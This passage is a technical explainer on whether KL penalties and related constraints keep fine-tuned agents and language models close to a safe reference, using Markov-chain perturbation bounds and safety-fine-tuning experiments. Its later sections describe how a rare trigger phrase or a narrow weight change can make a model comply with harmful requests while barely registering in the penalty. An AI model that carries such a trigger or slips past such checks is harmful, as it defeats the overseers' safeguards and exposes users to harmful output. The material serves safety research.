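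If the environment's response depends only on the current situation and action, a fixed policy and its environment together form a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. The chance of moving from state s to state s′ is

P(s′ | s) = Σ over a of π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

The stationary distribution d gives the long-run share of time the policy spends in each state. One more step leaves it unchanged, so d = dP, where d is a row vector and P is the matrix of transition probabilities.

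A language-model agent's state includes the text in its context. An agent that never discards text never returns to exactly the same state, so the theory fits best when the context is limited and the state consists of things that recur, such as a server's settings.

### From a change per step to a change in the long run

Write d₀ and P₀ for the reference policy's chain and d and P for the fine-tuned policy's. Start the process in the reference policy's long-run distribution and switch to the fine-tuned policy. After k steps the distribution is d₀Pᵏ, and if the chain forgets its start, this approaches d. Because d₀ = d₀P₀, the next step changes the distribution by

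d₀Pᵏ⁺¹ − d₀Pᵏ = d₀(P − P₀)Pᵏ

Adding up these changes gives the perturbation identity:

d − d₀ = Σ over k ≥ 0 of d₀(P − P₀)Pᵏ

The factor d₀(P − P₀) is the disturbance that one step of the new policy causes, and Pᵏ determines how much of it remains k steps later. The identity is exact, and versions of it have appeared in perturbation theory for decades. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) applies one version to networks of language-model agents.

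To turn the identity into a bound, let m_k be the largest total variation distance between the chain's distributions k steps after two different starting states. It measures how much the process still remembers of its start. The environment cannot enlarge the difference between two policies' action probabilities, so

TV(d, d₀) ≤ (m₀ + m₁ + m₂ + …) · E[ TV( π(· | s), π₀(· | s) ) ]

where the expectation is over states s from d₀. In words, the change in long-run behaviour is at most a condition number times the average change per step. If the mixing time is the number of steps t after which m_t is at most ½, then the memory at least halves every t steps, and the condition number is at most t · (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2t.

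Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, use a different condition number, based on Kemeny's constant. Kemeny's constant is the expected number of steps to reach a state drawn at random from the long-run distribution, and it is the same from every starting state. (Their definition counts a full return trip when the chosen state is the starting state, which adds 1, and their bound subtracts this 1.) Their theorem uses the largest constant over all policies, but the proof needs only the fine-tuned policy's constant.

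Kemeny's constant can be far too pessimistic when there are many states. If a chain jumps to a random one of a million states at every step, its starting state has no effect after the first step, so its memory adds up to 1. But its Kemeny's constant is about a million, because reaching any particular state takes about that many steps on average. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (Dai and Gluzman, 2021) identifies the smallest condition number that gives a valid bound for every change to a given chain. This number is never larger than the one from Kemeny's constant.

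These bounds average the change over the states that the reference policy visits, which a developer can sample before deployment, but they depend on how fast the fine-tuned policy mixes. Running the derivation from d to d₀ instead makes the bounds depend on how fast the reference policy mixes, but then the average is over the states that the fine-tuned policy visits. *Perturbation theory and uniform ergodicity for discrete-time Markov chains* (Mao and Song, 2020) uses the largest change in any state instead of an average. A developer can therefore rely on the reference policy's mixing only by controlling the change in every state, including those that the reference policy rarely reaches.

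### A server with its backups off

Suppose an agent maintains a server whose backups are either on (safe) or off (unsafe). At each step, the agent switches them off with probability p if they are on, and switches them back on with probability q if they are off. In the long run, the two kinds of switch happen equally often, so if u is the unsafe share of time, (1 − u) · p = u · q and

u = p / (p + q)

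Fine-tuning raises p from 0.000001 to 0.000101, at a cost of 0.00037 nats per step while the backups are on.

| Recovery chance per step, q | Unsafe share, before → after | Increase | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1% → 50% | 51-fold | 4,975 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% → 1% | 100-fold | 99 |
| 0.1 | 0.001% → 0.1% | 101-fold | 10 |

The condition number here is 1/(p + q), where p takes its new value, and the bound is exact. Abbas, Berkhout and Heidergott derive the same number for a general two-state chain in *A Critical Account of Perturbation Analysis of Markov Chains* (2016). Half of a disturbance remains after about 3,400 steps when the recovery chance is 0.0001, and after seven steps when it is 0.1.

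Fast recovery keeps the share of time spent in the unsafe state small, but it does not limit the relative increase in that share. The increase is largest in the bottom row, where it nearly equals the 101-fold rise in p. It is smaller in the top row only because a share of time cannot exceed 100%. Fast mixing is therefore enough for a developer who can tolerate backups being off 0.1% of the time, but it does not help a developer who needs the unsafe state to stay within ten times its original frequency.

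Short tests also understate the problem when recovery is slow. If q = 0.0001 and the backups start on, they are off at the end of only 9% of 1,000-step trials, compared with 50% of the time in the long run.

Fine-tuning can do even more damage by removing the recovery than by making the failure more likely. Suppose p stays at 0.000001 but the agent stops switching backups on again, so that q falls from 0.0001 to 0. The unsafe share rises from 1% to 100%. Yet the two policies diverge by only 0.0001 nats per step while the backups are off, and not at all while they are on. Averaged over the states that the reference policy visits, the divergence is a millionth of a nat. This small change has such a large effect because the fine-tuned policy's condition number is a million.

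The bound based on the reference policy's condition number, 9,901, also holds in this case. Multiplying that number by the largest change in any state, 0.0001, gives a maximum rise of 99 percentage points, which matches the actual rise. *A Note on the Bias and Kemeny's Constant in Markov Reward Processes* (2024) similarly derives bounds that hold even when the changed chain can no longer reach every state.

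A developer can also add a recovery mechanism outside the agent. If an independent program restores the server to a safe state with probability 0.001 at every step, whatever the agent does, the condition number is at most 1,000. Even if the agent never recovers by itself and p = 0.000101, the backups would be off only about 9% of the time.

### Drift along a line of 400 states

In the server example, one identifiable action causes the harm. A policy can also reach a dangerous state through many ordinary actions. Suppose an agent controls the water level in a reservoir with 400 possible levels. At each step, the agent raises the level by one with probability a and lowers it by one otherwise. A move past the highest or lowest level leaves the water level unchanged.

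In the long run, moves up from each level are as frequent as moves down from the level above. Each level's share is therefore a/(1 − a) times the share of the level below. With a = 0.49, that ratio is 0.961, and the top level's share is 0.961³⁹⁹ · (1 − 0.961), or about 5 in a billion. With a = 0.51, the ratio is 1.041 and the top level's share is 4%.

The change produces a KL divergence from the base policy of 0.51 · ln(0.51/0.49) + 0.49 · ln(0.49/0.51) = 0.0008 nats per step. No action becomes more than 4.1% more likely in any state, so a ratio cap of 1.05 per action would allow it. But the reservoir is at its top level about 8.6 million times as often, and it is in its upper half 99.97% of the time, up from 0.03%. Small insulin shortfalls accumulated in a similar way in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulated diabetes patient.

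The condition number must be large here, because the level drifts upward by only 0.02 per step and takes about 20,000 steps to climb from bottom to top. Kemeny's constant is 17,500. Multiplying it by the total variation distance per step, 0.02, gives a bound of 350, which is useless because the bounded quantity cannot exceed 1. A 5,000-step test that started near the bottom would hardly ever reach the top level. But the divergence adds up to 16 nats over a 20,000-step climb, so a KL budget for that whole period could have prevented the drift.

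The condition number depends more on how the states connect than on how many there are. Abbas and colleagues compare a ring, where each step can move only to a neighbouring state, with a star, where every state is at most two steps from any other. The ring's condition number grows in proportion to the number of states, while the star's stays the same.

### Bounds on relative change

A condition number limits how many percentage points a state's share can change by. For rare failures, a limit on the relative change would be more useful, and the Markov chain tree theorem provides one.

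Choose a state s, and for every other state pick one outgoing transition so that following the chosen transitions from anywhere eventually leads to s. Such a set of choices is a tree leading to s, and its weight is the product of the chosen transitions' probabilities. The theorem states that

d(s) = (total weight of trees leading to s) / (total weight of all trees)

With n states, each tree contains n − 1 transitions. If the probability of every transition between different states changes by a factor of at most c in either direction, each tree's weight changes by a factor of at most cⁿ⁻¹. The numerator and denominator of a state's share can change by this factor in opposite directions, so the share changes by a factor of at most c²⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾.

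This bound holds however slowly the chain mixes. (In *Sharp Entrywise Perturbation Bounds for Markov Chains* (Thiede, Van Koten and Weare, 2014), a version quoted from earlier work has the exponent n, which is too small. On a three-state line that mostly stays put, suppose the upward chances rise from 0.001 to 0.002 and the downward chances fall from 0.1 to 0.05. Nothing changes by more than a factor of 2, but the top state's share rises 15.5-fold, more than 2³.)

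In the reservoir, only one tree leads to the top level, and it consists of 399 upward moves. Its weight rises by a factor of (0.51/0.49)³⁹⁹, or about 8.6 million. Swapping 0.49 and 0.51 leaves the total weight of all trees unchanged, so the top level's share rises by exactly this factor. Any general bound must therefore grow exponentially with the number of states, although c⁷⁹⁸ is much higher than the actual increase here.

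The bound requires a limit on how much fine-tuning can lower an action's probability, as well as on how much it can raise it. A cap on increases alone would let an agent stop recovering, because removing a recovery action with a probability of 0.0001 makes the remaining actions only 0.01% more likely. The bound also fails if fine-tuning lets the agent move directly between two states when it could not before.

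Thiede and colleagues measure how sensitive the long-run shares are to each transition separately. For a move from state i to state j, let h be the probability that the chain, starting from i, reaches j before it returns to i. Raising the probability of that move by a small amount x changes the logarithm of any state's share by at most about x/h, and changes some state's by at least half that. A new route to j therefore has the most effect when the chain previously almost never reached j. In the server example, h is one in a million for the move that switches off the backups, so the shares are extremely sensitive to that move. In the reservoir example, h is about 0.49 for every upward move, so the shares are not very sensitive to any single move. The harm comes from changing the probabilities of all the upward moves in the same direction.

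*Perturbed Markov Chains* (Solan and Vieille, 2003) proves that changes to rare transitions have little effect on a chain's long-run behaviour, where "rare" means much less frequent than exits from the group of states that the process leaves least often. Switching the backups on again is not rare by this standard, even though the reference policy does it only about once in a million steps, because it is the only way back. The theorem therefore does not cover its removal. The theorem's constants are also too large for practical use. With ten states, it limits the relative change in the long-run share of time spent in each state to 1% only if the important transition probabilities change by less than about four parts in a thousand trillion.

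### Average reward and the discount factor

Trust-region methods also need to predict how an update will change the long-run average reward, written ρ. For a policy π and its predecessor π_old, Zhang and Ross start from the long-run version of the performance difference identity:

ρ(π) − ρ(π_old) = E[ A(s, a) ]

where s comes from the new policy's long-run distribution, a comes from the new policy, and A is again the advantage under the old policy. A training program has to average over the old policy's states instead, which causes an error of at most

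2 · ε · K · E[ TV( π(· | s), π_old(· | s) ) ]

where ε is the largest size of the expected advantage in any state, K is Kemeny's constant for the new policy (counting zero steps for the current state), and the expectation is over the old policy's states. K does the job that the length T does in the bounds for finite responses.

In the server example, let the reward be 1 when the backups are on and 0 when they are off. With q = 0.1, the program predicts that the average reward will fall by 0.0010, which is correct to within the guaranteed error of 0.000002. With q = 0.0001, it predicts a fall of 0.98, but the actual fall is 0.49. The guaranteed error is also 0.98, so the bound holds but is too loose to be useful.

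Zhang and Ross also use Pinsker's inequality to state the bound in terms of KL. This version guarantees that no state's long-run share changes by more than one percentage point only if the average KL per step stays below about 0.000002 nats when the condition number is 10, or below 8 trillionths of a nat when it is 4,975. The actual change can be much smaller than this worst case. In the server example with q = 0.1, a KL of 0.00037 nats raised the unsafe share by only 0.1 percentage points.

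Their practical algorithm performed much better than ordinary TRPO on the hardest of a set of simulated robot tasks. It does not calculate the guarantee, because that is impractical for large problems. The results therefore support optimising average reward but do not show that the bound was tight. *ACPO* (2023) adds limits on long-run average costs, such as the share of time spent in an unsafe state, and bounds how far one update can violate them.

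The original TRPO bound instead uses a discount factor γ, and it becomes useless for endless operation, where γ approaches 1. When the reward is put on a per-step scale, even the tighter published version multiplies the change per step by γ/(1 − γ), which goes to infinity, while the real difference in average reward stays finite. This happens because the derivation treats every disturbance as lasting for the whole discounted future, as if the process never recovered.

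Dai and Gluzman fix this by counting a disturbance only for as long as it lasts. They notice that a policy's discounted occupancy measure is the stationary distribution of a modified chain, which restarts from the initial state with probability 1 − γ at each step, so the perturbation identity applies to the modified chain. The table compares the two multipliers for the fine-tuned server agent.

| Discount factor | Older bound | New bound, q = 0.1 | New bound, q = 0.0001 |
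|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 9.1 | 97 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 9.9 | 832 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 10 | 3,322 |
| 1 | infinite | 10 | 4,975 |

When recovery takes much longer than the discounted future, as in the top right of the table, the older bound is nearly as good as the new one, but neither guarantees safety. The new bound's advantage is largest when recovery is fast.

### Failures with no way back

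Suppose now that the agent can delete the server's only copy of its data, with the same probabilities as before: 0.000001 per step under the reference policy and 0.000101 after fine-tuning. Nothing brings the data back, so q is 0 for both policies. The chance that the data has gone after N steps is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

After 10,000 steps, this is 1% under the reference policy and 64% after fine-tuning.

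A penalty on the stationary distributions alone could not distinguish these two policies. If the agent runs forever, either policy eventually deletes the data, so both stationary distributions put all their probability on the failed state. The distance between them is therefore zero, even though one policy takes a million steps on average to fail and the other takes 9,900.

A discounted occupancy measure does distinguish them, but it can understate the failure. The restarts in Dai and Gluzman's modified chain act like an artificial recovery that restores the data with probability 1 − γ at each step. With γ = 0.99, a common choice in training, the failed state's share rises from 0.01% to 1%. With γ = 0.9999, it rises from 1% to 50%, which is closer to the real risk over 10,000 steps. The discount factor therefore has to reflect how long the agent will operate, even if a smaller one makes training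 easier.

For irreversible failures, a useful KL limit has to cover a whole period of operation. The fine-tuned agent's expected KL over 10,000 steps is only about 2.3 nats, because it stops diverging from the reference policy once the data is gone. If the chance of failure over that period is 1% under the reference policy, guaranteeing that it stays below 2% for the fine-tuned agent would require a limit of about 0.004 nats. Spread evenly, that is 0.0000004 nats per step, and the per-step limit has to shrink further if the agent runs for longer.

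A ratio cap on the dangerous step is easier to interpret. If that step can become at most C times as likely, the chance of failure within N steps is at most N · C · p₀, where p₀ is the step's chance per step under the reference policy. With C = 10, N = 10,000 and p₀ = one in a million, the limit is 10%. The cap also ensures that the expected time to failure shrinks by a factor of at most C. It is enough only if the reference policy's risk over the agent's lifetime is so low that C times that risk is still acceptable.

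### Whether a penalty keeps the way back open

The guarantees for reversible failures depend on the fine-tuned policy's ability to recover. Roger, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* that the penalty itself can preserve this ability if the reference policy mixes well.

Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the optimal policy multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(value/β) and rescales. An action's value here includes its effect on later rewards. If the values of the actions in any one state differ by at most R, then the rescaled probability of every action is at least exp(−R/β) times what it was. The policy therefore keeps a guaranteed fraction of every recovery action. Other penalties guarantee different fractions:

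| R/β | KL averaged under the fine-tuned policy | KL averaged under the reference policy | Half the chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 14% | 33% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 9% | 0% |

Chi-squared does worst here, although it limits increases in rare failures better than KL. Once R reaches β, a chi-squared penalty can let the policy drop an action altogether. KL averaged under the reference policy does best because it penalises lost behaviour heavily. A developer who worries about both new failures and lost precautions may need two penalties.

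Suppose the reference policy mixes within m steps, meaning that its state distribution after m steps always contains a common part with weight w, whatever the starting state. If the fine-tuned policy keeps at least a fraction g of every action's probability, its distribution after m steps contains the same part with weight at least w · gᵐ. This guarantee is meaningful when recovery takes one or two steps, but for a ten-step recovery with g = 14%, it falls to less than three billionths of w. R can also be large when mixing is slow, because one action may then affect rewards for thousands of steps.

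Roger and colleagues studied learning speed rather than safety. In one experiment, an agent had to move between two rooms joined by a narrow corridor. When attempts to enter the corridor usually failed, a reference policy biased towards the doorway let the agent collect the samples it needed up to five times faster than an unbiased one. When entering was easy, the same bias made collection take three times as long. To improve mixing, a reference policy therefore has to steer the agent through the actual bottleneck, which for safety would be the way out of the unsafe state.

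The theorem assumes that the reference policy can reach every state from every other, so it does not cover irreversible failures. It also guarantees that the fine-tuned policy keeps visiting every state, including unsafe ones. A developer would want the penalty to preserve the policy's ability to leave unsafe states while allowing it to stop entering them.

### Machines with continuous actions

So far, every policy has chosen from a list of separate actions. Robots instead choose forces and angles from a continuous range, and a copied policy's angle almost never matches the original's exactly. If both policies are deterministic, even a difference of a thousandth of a degree makes the total variation distance between them 1 and the KL divergence infinite. Researchers therefore measure the distance between the actions themselves, but keeping that distance small gives weaker guarantees.

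Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show how weak they can be. They consider systems that are stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, both when nobody controls the system and when the expert does. They construct a family of such systems in which a smooth, deterministic imitator can have a small average error ε on the expert's own data, but any such imitator's error in operation on some member of the family is at least proportional to

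1.05ᴴ · ε

after H steps, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the imitator is. The factor is 131 after 100 steps and 2.3 million after 300. With separate actions such as tokens, the corresponding growth is at most polynomial.

The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. The demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell which system the imitator faces. Each expert's behaviour is stable in its own system but can be unstable in the other. Doing nothing would be stable in both, but it would not imitate either expert. In a simulation of this construction, taking random actions or no action caused larger errors than the trained policies at first. Those errors did not accumulate, and both approaches ended up better than all the trained policies.

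This result concerns a reference policy's distance from a deterministic expert, and the KL bounds still hold. If a reference policy adds random noise to its actions and a fine-tuned policy stays within a finite KL budget of it over a whole run, the budget limits how much any event's probability can differ between the two policies, however unstable the system is. But the reference policy may already have drifted far from the expert it imitates, which is a physical version of the imitation gap that Cohen and colleagues describe.

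Some remedies exist in robotics. In the same simulation, policies that committed to four or eight actions at a time accumulated less error than policies that chose each action separately, because they reacted less often to their own mistakes. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary imitation works if the expert's demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states and the expert keeps the system stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows how to collect such data by adding noise to the expert's actions during demonstrations, so that the recordings include recoveries from small errors. But if the system is unstable by itself, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid exponential error in the worst case.

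## Closeness on training prompts and behaviour on other prompts

Training programs compute the KL penalty on responses to the training prompts, so a small KL limits changes in behaviour only on those prompts. Fine-tuned language models can therefore go wrong on other prompts, much as robots that imitate an expert go wrong in states that the demonstrations did not cover.

The limit on KL extends to deployment prompts only if they also occur in training. If no prompt is more than c times as common in deployment as in training, the average KL in deployment is at most c times the average in training. For example, if c is 10 and the training average is 0.01 nats, the deployment average is at most 0.1 nats. If users send a kind of prompt that never occurs in training, no value of c is large enough, so there is no guarantee.

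### A trigger phrase

A small total KL gives little protection even on training prompts if they are rare. Li and colleagues proved that it doesn't limit the divergence in any one context. If two policies diverge by M nats in a context with probability K/M and agree everywhere else, their total KL is K nats, however large M is.

Suppose one training prompt in a million contains a certain phrase. When a harmful request contains the phrase, the reference policy complies 0.1% of the time and the fine-tuned policy 99.9% of the time. The divergence on those prompts is 6.9 nats in either direction, but it adds only 0.0000069 nats to the average. A run that samples 100,000 prompts has a 90% chance of never including the phrase, in which case the measured divergence is zero.

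The phrase can be common in deployment even though it is rare in training, because an attacker who discovers it can put it in every request. The model will then comply almost every time.

Someone could create such a trigger by tampering with the training data. Training can also change behaviour on unseen prompts by accident, because a network uses the same weights for every prompt. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset makes a model broadly harmful.

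### Weight changes that cost almost no KL

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, use a standard approximation to show which weight changes a KL penalty fails to restrain. Let u be a small change to the reference policy's weights, and let s(y) be the gradient of ln π₀(y | x) with respect to those weights. The log-probability of a response y then changes by about u · s(y), and

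KL ≈ ½ · E[ (u · s(y))² ] = ½ · uᵀFu, where F = E[ s(y) s(y)ᵀ ]

The expectation is over training prompts and the reference policy's responses to them. The first-order term is zero because the probabilities must still add up to 1. The matrix F is the Fisher information. The KL is about half the average squared change in log-probability, so a weight change adds almost nothing to the KL if it barely affects the probabilities of the usual responses to the training prompts.

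For example, suppose the log-odds of refusing a harmful request are a + b · z, where z is 0 when the conversation begins with a safety prompt (an instruction to refuse harmful requests) and 1 in plain chat. With a = 4 and b = 0, the model refuses 98% of the time in both settings. Changing b to −4 doesn't affect its behaviour under the safety prompt, so the KL there is zero. In plain chat, refusals fall to 50% and the KL is 1.3 nats. If every training prompt includes the safety prompt, the KL penalty stays at zero despite this change.

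Large models have many such directions. In one of Latif and colleagues' experiments, a model with 3.09 billion weights generated 14.3 million tokens during training. Keeping the log-probability of each of those tokens fixed, to first order, would constrain less than 0.5% of the possible directions.

However, the reward doesn't push the policy in a direction that adds exactly zero KL on the training prompts. The reward gradient is an average of s(y) weighted by how well each response scored, so if u · s(y) is zero for every response, the gradient has no component along u. In the example above, plain gradient descent would leave b at 0. The danger comes from directions that add a little KL on the training prompts and much more on other prompts, and from optimisers that don't follow the gradient exactly. Adam, the usual choice, rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so a weight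 that hardly affects responses to the training prompts can move about as far as one that affects them a lot.

### Training with a safety prompt and testing without one

Latif and colleagues' experiments had the same mismatch between training and testing. The team tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, refuse harmful requests more often. Every training conversation included a safety prompt, but they left it out of the final test because people who download an open model may not use one.

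One copy was trained with GRPO and a KL penalty (β = 0.04) on 800 harmful and 200 harmless requests. Two others were trained by evolution strategies, which add random noise to the weights, score the resulting models and move the weights towards the versions that scored well. One of these two also had a weight anchor, which pulled the weights 0.5% of the way back to their starting values at every update. The safety test used 200 harmful requests, with eight responses to each.

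| Model | Unsafe responses in plain chat | Correct on 200 mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B before training | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 15.2% | 88.0% |
| Evolution strategies | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| Evolution strategies with weight anchor | 9.9% | 92.5% |

The average KL logged during the GRPO run stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token. Latif and colleagues point out that Pinsker's inequality cannot be used to derive a limit on unsafe responses in plain chat from this figure, because KL was measured only under the safety prompt.

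The limit is weak even under the safety prompt. Responses averaged about 770 tokens, so 0.0019 nats per token is nearly 1.5 nats per response. That would allow the unsafe rate to change by about 85 percentage points. The logged figure is also only a rough estimate of the true KL, because the program sampled tokens at a reduced temperature, which favours likely tokens, but calculated the KL from the unadjusted probabilities.

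After GRPO, the unsafe rate in plain chat changed by −0.2 points (95% confidence interval −1.9 to +1.6). The experiment therefore shows that closeness on training prompts does not guarantee similar behaviour on other prompts, but it does not show that the model became less safe. The clearest sign of change on other prompts was in mathematics, which the training did not target. The GRPO model gave no final answer to 49 of the 200 problems, compared with 23 to 26 for the other three models. Its accuracy also fell, but the drop was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

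A weight anchor avoids the dependence on prompts because it penalises weight changes equally in every direction. Latif and colleagues found that, with otherwise identical settings, it lowered the unsafe rate by 3.8 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.1). But they trained each version only once and did not measure how far the weights moved. They also did not estimate how sharply behaviour can change with the weights, which is needed to turn a limit on weight changes into a limit on unsafe behaviour.

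Changing the context can make a model less safe even when its weights stay the same. Qwen3 models can answer directly or write out their reasoning first. Turning on reasoning raised the share of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7B model and from 16.4% to 18.9% in the 4B model. A fine-tuned policy identical to its reference would have the same weakness, so a reference policy vetted in one mode also needs vetting in the other.

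### The OLMo 3 checkpoints

Latif and colleagues also tested twelve published versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They used SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests in 44 categories. The table gives the share of requests that received an unsafe answer.

| Version | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% |
| Reinforcement learning from the base model: general tasks | 55.7% |
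| … mathematics | 35.1% |
| … code | 25.7% |
| … a mixture of tasks | 20.2% |
| … following instructions | 10.3% |
| Instruction model after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% |
| Final instruction model | 3.9% |
| Reasoning model before reinforcement learning | 12.2% |
| Final reasoning model | 7.6% |

The rise from 39.0% to 55.7% probably occurred without a KL penalty, so it is not good evidence that KL penalties fail. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, describes a version of GRPO without the penalty, and the runs that started from the base model probably used the same method. The base model, like DAPO's starting model, also had no safety training to preserve.

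*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) tested a penalty for moving away from the reference policy on a 7B reasoning model. In the second stage of training, a coefficient of only 0.001 pulled the model almost all the way back to that policy. Its mathematics scores then stopped improving, so the team trained its released models without a penalty.

The instruction model's low figures are probably due more to its training data than to its closeness to the base policy. According to *Olmo 3*, the model's supervised training included about 110,000 safety prompts. More surprisingly, the reasoning model gave unsafe answers less often after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category and no KL penalty. Safety can therefore improve as well as decline after training on other prompts.

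Comparisons between published checkpoints can't show what caused either change, because the versions differ in their training data, rewards and prompt formats. Neither Latif and colleagues nor the OLMo developers report each version's KL from its starting policy. Small differences may also be noise. When Latif and colleagues tested the supervised instruction model again with the same settings, its unsafe rate rose from 3.0% to 3.9%, matching the final model's rate. To isolate the penalty's effect, someone would have to train the same starting model on the same prompts with and without the penalty, then measure both KL and refusals on prompts outside the training set.

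### Refusals and the first few tokens

An average can also hide a change within a single response. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. A model usually goes on to refuse after beginning with "I cannot" and to help after beginning with "Sure".

Suppose the reference policy starts its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" 1% of the time, the fine-tuned policy does so 99% of the time, and the two behave identically after that word. The KL is 4.5 nats at the first token and zero at every later token. Over a 1,000-token answer, the average is 0.0045 nats per token, low enough to pass some of the thresholds that Hu and colleagues used in *FlashREINFORCE*. With 770-token answers, a model that changed in this way on a third of its prompts, and not at all on the rest, would average 0.0019 nats per token, the figure Latif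 and colleagues logged.

A KL budget for the whole response would detect the change, because 4.5 nats is a large total. But a budget of 1 nat would still let the share of answers beginning with "Sure" rise from 1% to 36%.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, instead apply the penalty to the tokens that matter most for refusals. They identified these tokens by having a safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B model answer harmful requests and comparing its next-token probabilities with those of the base model it was made from. They kept the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most on average, including "I", "cannot" and "Such". Making these tokens more likely in the base model cut the success rate of harmful requests from 33.5% to 0.5%. When they did the same with random tokens, the rate was 35%.

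Their method, PACT, adds a KL penalty on those 50 tokens to supervised fine-tuning, with more weight on the tokens whose probability had risen most. The KL is averaged under the reference policy, so it heavily penalises the loss of behaviour that policy had. In one test, they fine-tuned the safety-trained model on 4,500 news-classification examples mixed with 500 harmful ones. Before fine-tuning, 7% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, succeeded. The table shows the success rate after fine-tuning as they added each part of the method.

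| Penalty during fine-tuning | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 95.0% |
| KL on all tokens | 73.0% |
| KL on the 50 safety tokens | 69.0% |
| … with more weight on the most important tokens | 51.5% |
| … with a second reference that does not see the prompt | 10.5% |
| … with that reference used mainly for early tokens | 13.5% |

Restricting the penalty to safety tokens helped by only 4 points. By far the largest gain came from changing the reference policy's input. Supervised fine-tuning computes the penalty on the text of the training examples, some of which contain harmful answers. Even a safety-trained model becomes less likely to refuse a harmful request when it is also given the start of a helpful answer, so staying close to its predictions on such text does little to preserve refusals. Wang and colleagues therefore mix in predictions that the reference policy makes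 from the answer alone.

PACT worked less well on some other tasks. When the harmless examples were school mathematics problems, 29.5% of the harmful requests still succeeded. When the news data contained no harmful examples, ordinary fine-tuning raised the success rate of harmful requests only from 7% to 8%, so PACT had little to prevent. PACT also depends on the model using recognisable words to avoid harm. A coding agent that deletes the wrong directory may never reach a point where "I cannot" was a likely next token.

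### Limiting drift on chosen prompts

Developers can also measure drift on prompts they choose for the purpose. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) does this when selecting data for supervised fine-tuning. The developer supplies a small set of examples of the target task, a large pool of possible training examples, and a set of reference prompts on which behaviour should stay the same. The method first calculates the best small weight change, then looks for training examples that would produce it.

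Let g be the gradient of the loss on the target task, and F the Fisher information on the reference prompts. The best change u maximises the expected improvement, −g · u, subject to two limits:

½ · uᵀFu ≤ ρ and ‖u‖ ≤ ε

The first is a drift budget and the second keeps the change small enough for the approximation to hold. When both limits bind, the solution is

u ∝ −(F + αI)⁻¹ g

where I is the identity matrix and α is a number chosen so that the drift exactly uses up the budget. Each direction's share of the update is divided by its drift cost plus α, so costly directions shrink most.

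Suppose moving in one direction causes 25 times as much drift as moving the same distance in another, and both directions help the target task equally. With drift weights of 25 and 1 and α = 1, the method divides the gradient's first component by 26 and its second by 2. The resulting step gives 76% of the improvement and 9% of the drift of a gradient step of the same length. If only the high-drift direction improved the task, this trade-off would not be available.

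The program then picks examples one at a time so that their combined gradient comes close to the ideal update, and fine-tunes on them in the usual way. To keep the computation manageable, it works with at most a few hundred directions instead of billions of weights.

Jung and colleagues compared SAFE-DRIFT with four other methods for selecting the same amount of data, including random selection. They used 7B OLMo 2 models and averaged the results over three runs. The table gives changes from the starting model in each test's own units. For StereoSet, which measures stereotyping, a change closer to zero is better.

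| Training data | Target test: SAFE-DRIFT (others) | Reference test: SAFE-DRIFT (others) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | HumanEval: +0.132 (+0.116 to +0.136) | StereoSet: +0.15 (+0.54 to +1.16) |
| Medical questions | MedQA: +0.015 (+0.021 to +0.039) | TruthfulQA: −0.038 (−0.083 to −0.062) |
| Emotional support | ESConv: +0.039 (+0.037 to +0.053) | GSM8K: +0.084 (+0.064 to +0.072) |
| Instructions | IFEval: +4.1 (−0.4 to +3.5) | MMLU: +0.5 (−0.8 to +0.5) |

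In the medical experiment, limiting drift reduced how much the model learned, because most of the examples that would have improved its medical answers also pushed it in directions that affected the reference prompts. The model trained with SAFE-DRIFT therefore kept more of its truthfulness but learned the least medicine. The StereoSet result is uncertain because its standard deviation across runs was 0.66, larger than the gap between SAFE-DRIFT and random selection.

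In further coding experiments with five Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models, SAFE-DRIFT reduced the KL on held-out reference prompts by 31% to 60% compared with training on all the data. But it trained on only 15% of the examples, which could account for much of the reduction. Among methods that chose the same number of examples, it had the lowest KL for two of the five models.

If the approximation were exact, the drift budget ρ would also limit the rise in probability of any set of bad outputs to √(ρ/2), on average over the reference prompts. In the coding experiment in the table, ρ was 0.00001, so the limit would be 0.2 percentage points. In the medical experiment, ρ was 1, so the limit would be 71 percentage points, which guarantees very little.

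None of the four experiments used harmful requests as reference prompts, so they don't show whether the method preserves refusals. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a reference set that leaves out important behaviour will underestimate the true drift. Encouragingly, in the medical setting, scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, stayed above the starting model's even when the reference prompts came from other tests. A trigger phrase that nobody thought to include in the reference set would be a much harder case. Jung and colleagues also warn that their approximation may fail for reinforcement learning, in which many updates can carry the policy far from its starting point.

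## Experiments that anchor a language model to a safe reference

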